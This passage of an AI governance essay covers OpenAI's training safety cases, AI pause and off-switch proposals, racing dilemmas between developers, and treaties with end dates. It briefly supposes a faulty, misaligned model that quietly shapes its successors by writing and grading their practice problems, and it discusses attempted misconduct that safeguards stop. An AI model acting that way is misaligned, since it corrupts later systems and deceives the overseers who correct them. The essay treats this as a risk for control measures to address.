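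The comparison with o3 shows that the altered model stayed below a fixed threshold. The comparison with other open models instead uses a moving baseline, which now includes gpt-oss for whoever publishes next. A study limited to biology and hacking also could not reveal much about slower effects, such as how much companies would come to depend on the model.

### Safety cases for training

Hospital and airline regulators usually ask whether equipment is safe without waiting for an accident. In several industries, the operator must argue beforehand that it is safe, in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

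OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, moves this demand earlier by proposing that developers be required to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI systems keep gaining new abilities, which makes them harder to understand than aircraft or nuclear plants.

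*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. The training team writes the case. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a flaw in the system that contains the model, undermines the argument.

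A pause here needs only one worried person, unlike a withdrawal that needs three people's consent. If three reviewers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of objecting to an unsafe run, at least one would object 87.5 per cent of the time. Reviewers who work for the same chief executive are unlikely to be that independent.

Two of the guidelines directly address reversal. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, lists one as the ability to roll back, which presumably means returning to an earlier version of a model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another Chinese report, describes the other, which requires staff to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model so that they can remove its influence.

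Tracing matters because developers use models to make other models. Suppose a faulty model spends a month writing practice problems for three successors and grading their answers before anyone finds the fault. Deleting the faulty model would not undo what the successors learned from its work. The company could retrain them from the last versions that the faulty model had not influenced, but without good records it would have to guess which models to distrust. None of the other rules and policies considered here covers how one step affects the next in as much detail.

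The proposal has large gaps. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the internal use or release of models. Mowshowitz thinks that even the full list would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count attempted misconduct as an incident even when safeguards stop it, since near misses show what a model is inclined to do.

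OpenAI has since extended the approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Outsiders can check some of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that four organisations have agreed to assess models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

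Each safety case still supports one run or one model, and it is written by the company that wants to continue. Like Anthropic's pledge to pause, the policy is voluntary, and the company can change it. Nothing described so far requires OpenAI to add up the remaining risk from all its runs, let alone its rivals' runs.

According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has suggested a wider approach that would require all leading developers to show that their safeguards were adequate at a series of agreed thresholds before going further. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The thresholds would apply to successive models from different companies, and would ease a company's fear that its rivals would continue if it stopped. The proposal does not yet specify where the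 thresholds would be or what developers would have to show at each.

| Rule or policy | Reversibility | Sequences | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA | Agencies must report irreversible commitments of federal resources | Agencies may not split one project into parts | Separate projects that depend on each other; most AI decisions |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Part of a score with four levels | Departments reassess a system when it changes | Combined effects of several systems; whether a department could stop using one |
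| EU Code of Practice | One feature of systemic risk | Developers assess a model throughout its life and consider knock-on harms | A higher standard for releases that nobody can recall |
| California's law | Not part of the definition of catastrophe | Counts harm from a single incident | Harm that accumulates |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Covers harm that is immediate or beyond repair | Fixed baselines for some abilities; tracks the speed of AI research | How hard a release is to undo; slow social harm |
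| Marginal-risk clauses | Usually ignored | Compare each model with those already available | Growth of the total; whether the baseline is temporary |
| Worst-case study of gpt-oss | Tested what others could do after release | Compared one release with existing models | Later techniques; dangers outside biology and hacking |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Rollback, pausing and tracing of a model's influence | Review before training continues and at each later stage | Total risk across runs and companies |

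## When should options be kept open, and when closed on purpose?

Governments could respond to the gaps in these rules by passing stricter laws now, or by preparing to pass better ones later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue for preparing. They want governments to keep as many choices open as possible until people know more about where AI is heading. But keeping an option open can also do harm. Two rivals who are both free to race may end up racing, although each would prefer that neither could.

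### Preparing to regulate

The proposal rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will cause a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI is "transformative".
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and dangers it will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight.
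4. Governments need years to build the skills and institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock treat transformative AI as a possibility and don't try to prove that it is coming. The uncertainty is a reason to wait before writing detailed rules, but preparation takes a long time, which is a reason to start it now.

Most of the essay's measures would give governments information. The Biden administration, for example, proposed a rule under which about five companies would each have emailed the government every few months about their safety tests and security. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. The essay also calls for stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's new law on catastrophic AI risks protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks. A company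 could also release a dangerous model without breaking any law.

Legislatures can also let agencies define which models a law covers. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the definition much faster than the legislature could pass a new bill.

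Governments would also hire more experts, test models themselves and help developers protect their weights from theft. Protecting weights fits the theory of options especially well because it lets a developer delay releasing a dangerous model until defences are ready. The delay achieves much less if a foreign government already has a copy of the weights.

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on such measures. They argue that, given the stakes, even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing would justify its cost a thousand times over.

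This supports spending far more than governments do now, but not without limit. Suppose a good outcome is worth $1,000 trillion, or roughly nine years of the world's economic output. A $10 billion programme with a 5 per cent chance of raising the odds of that outcome by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $50 billion. If the next $10 billion achieved a tenth as much, it would be worth only $5 billion and governments should not spend it. Returns would probably fall quickly, since few people know how to test frontier models. Political capital is also limited, so a government that uses it on one measure may have too little left for another.

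The essay gives two reasons why the high stakes may not justify strict rules that slow innovation. Slowing AI in democracies may not reduce the danger, because research would continue in authoritarian states, and advanced AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. The case for holding back on regulation therefore depends on how much good early rules are judged to do, as well as on the value of keeping options open.

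### Critics on both sides

Some people think preparation is not enough. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rate the danger of each.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International "off switch", then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Single US government project | High | Low | High | High |
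| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements and, like Barnett's list of fifteen dangers, come from an institute that favours a halt. Barnett and Scher doubt that light regulation can last, because they expect governments to intervene once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. Until then, the two expect companies to publish models that could help terrorists.

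Their off switch, the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development everywhere, is also an option, so the two sides disagree partly about how much a government must prepare to have a real choice. None of the main measures in *Radical Optionality* would let a government stop a training run. If a government had a 60 per cent chance of noticing a serious danger and a 40 per cent chance of having the power and will to stop it, it would prevent 24 per cent of such dangers. Raising the chance of noticing to 90 per cent would increase this to 36 per cent, while raising the chance of acting to 90 per cent would increase it to 54 per cent.

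Bullock (2026) replies that people who want strict limits should still prefer these measures to the status quo. That seems right, unless politicians treat a reporting law as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

Libertarians have the opposite worry, that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that hiring experts and collecting reports are hard to abuse. They deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. They write that the US Department of War, in a contract dispute, appeared to be punishing Anthropic with powers meant for foreign adversaries. Yet in a real emergency, people might want the government to have those powers. They suggest, as one partial remedy, requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

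An international off switch makes this worry more serious. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, supports building the ability to slow AI down, but his main concern is that using it could concentrate power. Within one country, an AI regulator could approve models without building any, as aviation regulators do with aircraft, but rival countries have no neutral regulator between them. If the United States had to show an international panel that its next model was safe, the evidence might include its most valuable secrets, and American officials would assume that a Chinese member of the panel would pass them on.

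Countries could avoid this problem by merging their work into one shared project, or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on the others. Either would give enormous power to whoever was in charge. Carlsmith adds that unrestrained development could also concentrate power, and that a slower pace might give people time to build better checks, so the overall effect is uncertain. Even Barnett and Scher rate the danger of bad lock-in as medium under their preferred plan, the same as under light regulation.

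The hardest objection to *Radical Optionality* is that not regulating also closes options. *Radical Optionality* itself makes this point about a 2025 proposal to ban American states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023), so it would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or to replace the state laws with a national one. Winter and Bullock want Congress to "make any binding, committal decisions under as little uncertainty as possible".

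Waiting to regulate AI preserves a government's options only where companies' decisions are easy to undo. While the government is hiring experts, a developer may publish the weights of a dangerous model, which can't then be recalled. Customers may also come to depend on systems that the government later wants to restrict. A law requiring outside tests before a developer publishes its most capable model would be an early rule, and it might delay publication by several months, but it would leave more options open than having no rule.

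### What AI researchers think of fixed limits

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, mostly researchers at AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split over whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments if crossed.

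Even supporters saw problems with these limits. A precise limit is easy to enforce but may not match the danger. For example, a model might reach a given test score and be harmless, or become dangerous without reaching it. Some participants doubted that anyone could check compliance without intrusive surveillance. One feared that governments would set limits either too early, which would block useful work, or too late to help.

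Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far a company had automated its research. According to the paper's abstract, almost all participants favoured such measures. The two findings are compatible, because a person can want both reports and limits. The study can't show how common these views are. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants' positions into categories.

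The interviews also suggest that a rule should apply even when a company does not release a model. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, only four expected companies to give the public access to models that could do AI research.

One participant called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". An adaptive rule can respond to new evidence, but only if people trust whoever interprets it. An adaptive speed limit might work for a regulator dealing with one firm. It would be harder for two rival governments, because each would suspect the other of interpreting the evidence to suit itself.

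The lead interviewer reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement about pacing AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request. The signatories wanted the option to slow research, but they didn't say when anyone should use it.

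### A game that both developers lose

The option to slow down doesn't help if each developer is afraid to use it first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can gain by giving up choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will fight. Schelling also observed that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, since few people would lend to a borrower that no court could force to repay.

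Suppose that two AI developers, A and B, each choose between holding back and racing. The table gives the benefit to each.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
| **A races** | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. As long as both keep the option to race, both use it, and each gets 4 instead of the 10 they would each get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

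Promises alone don't help, because each developer still gets more by racing after both have promised not to. It also doesn't help if only A gives up the option, for example by selling its chips, because B can then race and get 12 while A gets nothing. But suppose both developers put their chips under the control of an inspector who will switch them off if either starts to race. If both can verify that the inspector has this power, neither can race, and both are better off without that option because each gets 10.

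An imperfect inspector can still deter cheating. Suppose the inspector can't switch off the chips but discovers cheating with probability d, early enough for the other developer to start racing too. A cheat gets 4 if caught and 12 if not, which averages 12 − 8d. Cheating is worth less than 10 if d is above 1/4. The honest developer might still insist on a better inspector, since it gets nothing if the cheating goes unnoticed.

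Repeating the game has a similar effect, because a developer that cheats in one round can expect its rival to race in the next. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that the United States and China are in this position, because each would probably find out if the other sped up. Either country could promise to build only a certain number of power stations a year, keep the promise, and see whether the other did the same. But this works only while there is a next round, and if a few months of very rapid progress could put one country permanently ahead, the other might have no chance to respond.

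The payoffs may also favour holding back more than those in the table do. In an example from Carlsmith, humanity faces a 50 per cent risk of extinction if your country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose you value a world led by your country at 100, one led by your rival at 50, a shared one at 75, and extinction at 0. If your rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and holding back is worth 0.9 × 75 = 67.5, so you do better to hold back too.

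If your rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4 × 50 = 20, while joining the race, with an even chance of winning, is worth 35. On these figures, you should hold back if you are at least 46 per cent sure that your rival will too. This kind of game is called a stag hunt. A treaty is easier to make work in a stag hunt because each side needs reassurance more than the threat of punishment. But, as Carlsmith accepts, a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever the others do.

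### Treaties, bans and rights

A treaty on AI would need an inspector like the one in the game. Inspectors can count chips in large data centres, but finding a small team working on better algorithms is much harder. Carlsmith uses an estimate, near the low end of Barnett's range, that the computing power needed for the same result halves about every eight months. If the leading developers stopped and a secret project with a tenth of their computing power kept improving at that rate, it would catch up in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half.

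Progress would probably be slower during a halt because fewer people and chips would be devoted to it. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could enforce limits for at least a few years but doubts they could for decades. Field points out that the technology for verifying such a treaty doesn't yet exist on the necessary scale, and recommends that the United States pay to develop it. Governments therefore can't yet choose the outcome worth 10 to each side. Research on verification would give them the option of binding themselves later, so people who want to keep options open and people who want a treaty both have reason to support it.

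Binding rules can also protect people from their own later decisions. The political theorist Jon Elster studied such self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). A ban with no exceptions can provide this protection. If a developer may break a limit whenever a rival's progress is alarming enough, it will be tempted to judge the progress alarming in order to break the limit.

The same reasoning supports entrenched rights, which bind governments. If a government could suspend a right whenever the right became inconvenient, people would have little protection when they most needed it. The German constitution of 1949, for example, forbids any amendment that would affect its principle of human dignity.

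In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more sceptical about comparing constitutions to self-binding, because the people who write them often aim to bind others rather than themselves. This makes mistakes more serious. The US Constitution, for example, barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress stop the import of enslaved people. Enslaved people had no say in this rule, and those who opposed it had to wait twenty years.

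A binding rule on AI could also be a mistake. It might ban a kind of research that turns out to be the best route to safe systems, or keep useful medicines from people long after the danger has passed. Ordinary laws become obsolete too. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home recording, which the personal computer made mostly irrelevant almost as soon as Congress passed it. A legislature that notices such a mistake can repeal an ordinary law by itself, but changing a treaty may require the consent of a country that benefits from the mistake.

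### Commitments with an end date

A commitment can bind people for a fixed period and then end unless they renew it. Forethought recommends this for major new laws and institutions, especially those dealing with questions nobody can yet answer, such as what rights AI systems should have or how a joint AI project should be run. The period might be 20 years, or it could depend on how much computing had taken place, since AI systems might fit decades of ordinary progress into a few years. Thomas Jefferson did not want the dead to rule the living, so he thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years.

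The two-developer game shows what an end date could be worth. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the danger is real and the payoffs are as before. There is a 30 per cent chance that AI turns out to be safe, and then each developer would get 16 by going ahead at full speed. A permanent agreement to hold back is worth 10 to each developer. An agreement that ends only if AI proves safe is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 16 = 11.8 to each.

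That assumes that the agreement always ends when it should and never when it shouldn't. Let k be the chance that it ends if AI is safe, and e the chance that it lapses although the danger is real:

```
value of a temporary agreement = 10 + 1.8k − 4.2e
```

If k is 0.9 and e is 0.1, the temporary agreement is worth 11.2, more than a permanent one. If k is 0.5 and e is 0.3, it is worth about 9.6, less than a permanent one. The choice depends on how temporary agreements behave in practice.

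An end date can make an agreement easier to reach. According to Forethought, this helped with Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first agreements were interim. Negotiations on permanent terms began after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later.

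Temporary measures can last much longer than first planned. Robert Peel reintroduced Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament has been renewing it ever since. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave investigators new powers and set end dates for 16 of the provisions. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020.

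Other temporary rules have ended on time. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban expired in 2004 because its supporters could not get it renewed. The Constitution protected the slave trade until 1808, and Congress banned the trade from 1 January of that year, the first day it could.

These few well-known cases suggest that it matters who gains from renewing a temporary arrangement, though they can't show how often such arrangements expire. Governments like to keep taxes, and security agencies like to keep powers. The weapons ban had determined opponents, who only had to block its renewal. A temporary limit on AI companies would probably resemble the weapons ban, since the companies would strongly want it to lapse. Temporary powers for a government to inspect or take over AI projects would be more like the powers of 2001.

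If so, the two should not have the same kind of end date. A limit on companies could continue until a legislature or an independent body decided, after a required review, that it was no longer needed. An emergency power could end automatically unless a large majority voted to keep it. These rules would reduce the chance that the limit ended too early or the emergency power lasted too long, but they would make the opposite mistakes more likely.

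Staged release is a similar compromise for a single developer. The developer makes a small release, watches what happens, and then decides on the next. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps, from the smallest version in February to the full one in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Each step was irreversible, but until November OpenAI could still keep the full version private.

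The early stages are useful only if they can reveal the danger of the later ones. A small version of a model may not show what the full version can do, and criminals may need more than a few months to learn to use it. The developer also loses some control over later stages if others catch up. Two graduate students published their own copy of the full GPT-2 in August, three months before OpenAI released the original.

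Officials may also use temporary government powers to get those powers renewed. A government that could inspect every AI company might use what it learned to pressure its critics before a renewal vote, and each renewal could bring it closer to MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity. The people who decide whether to renew such a power should therefore be those its holders can influence least.
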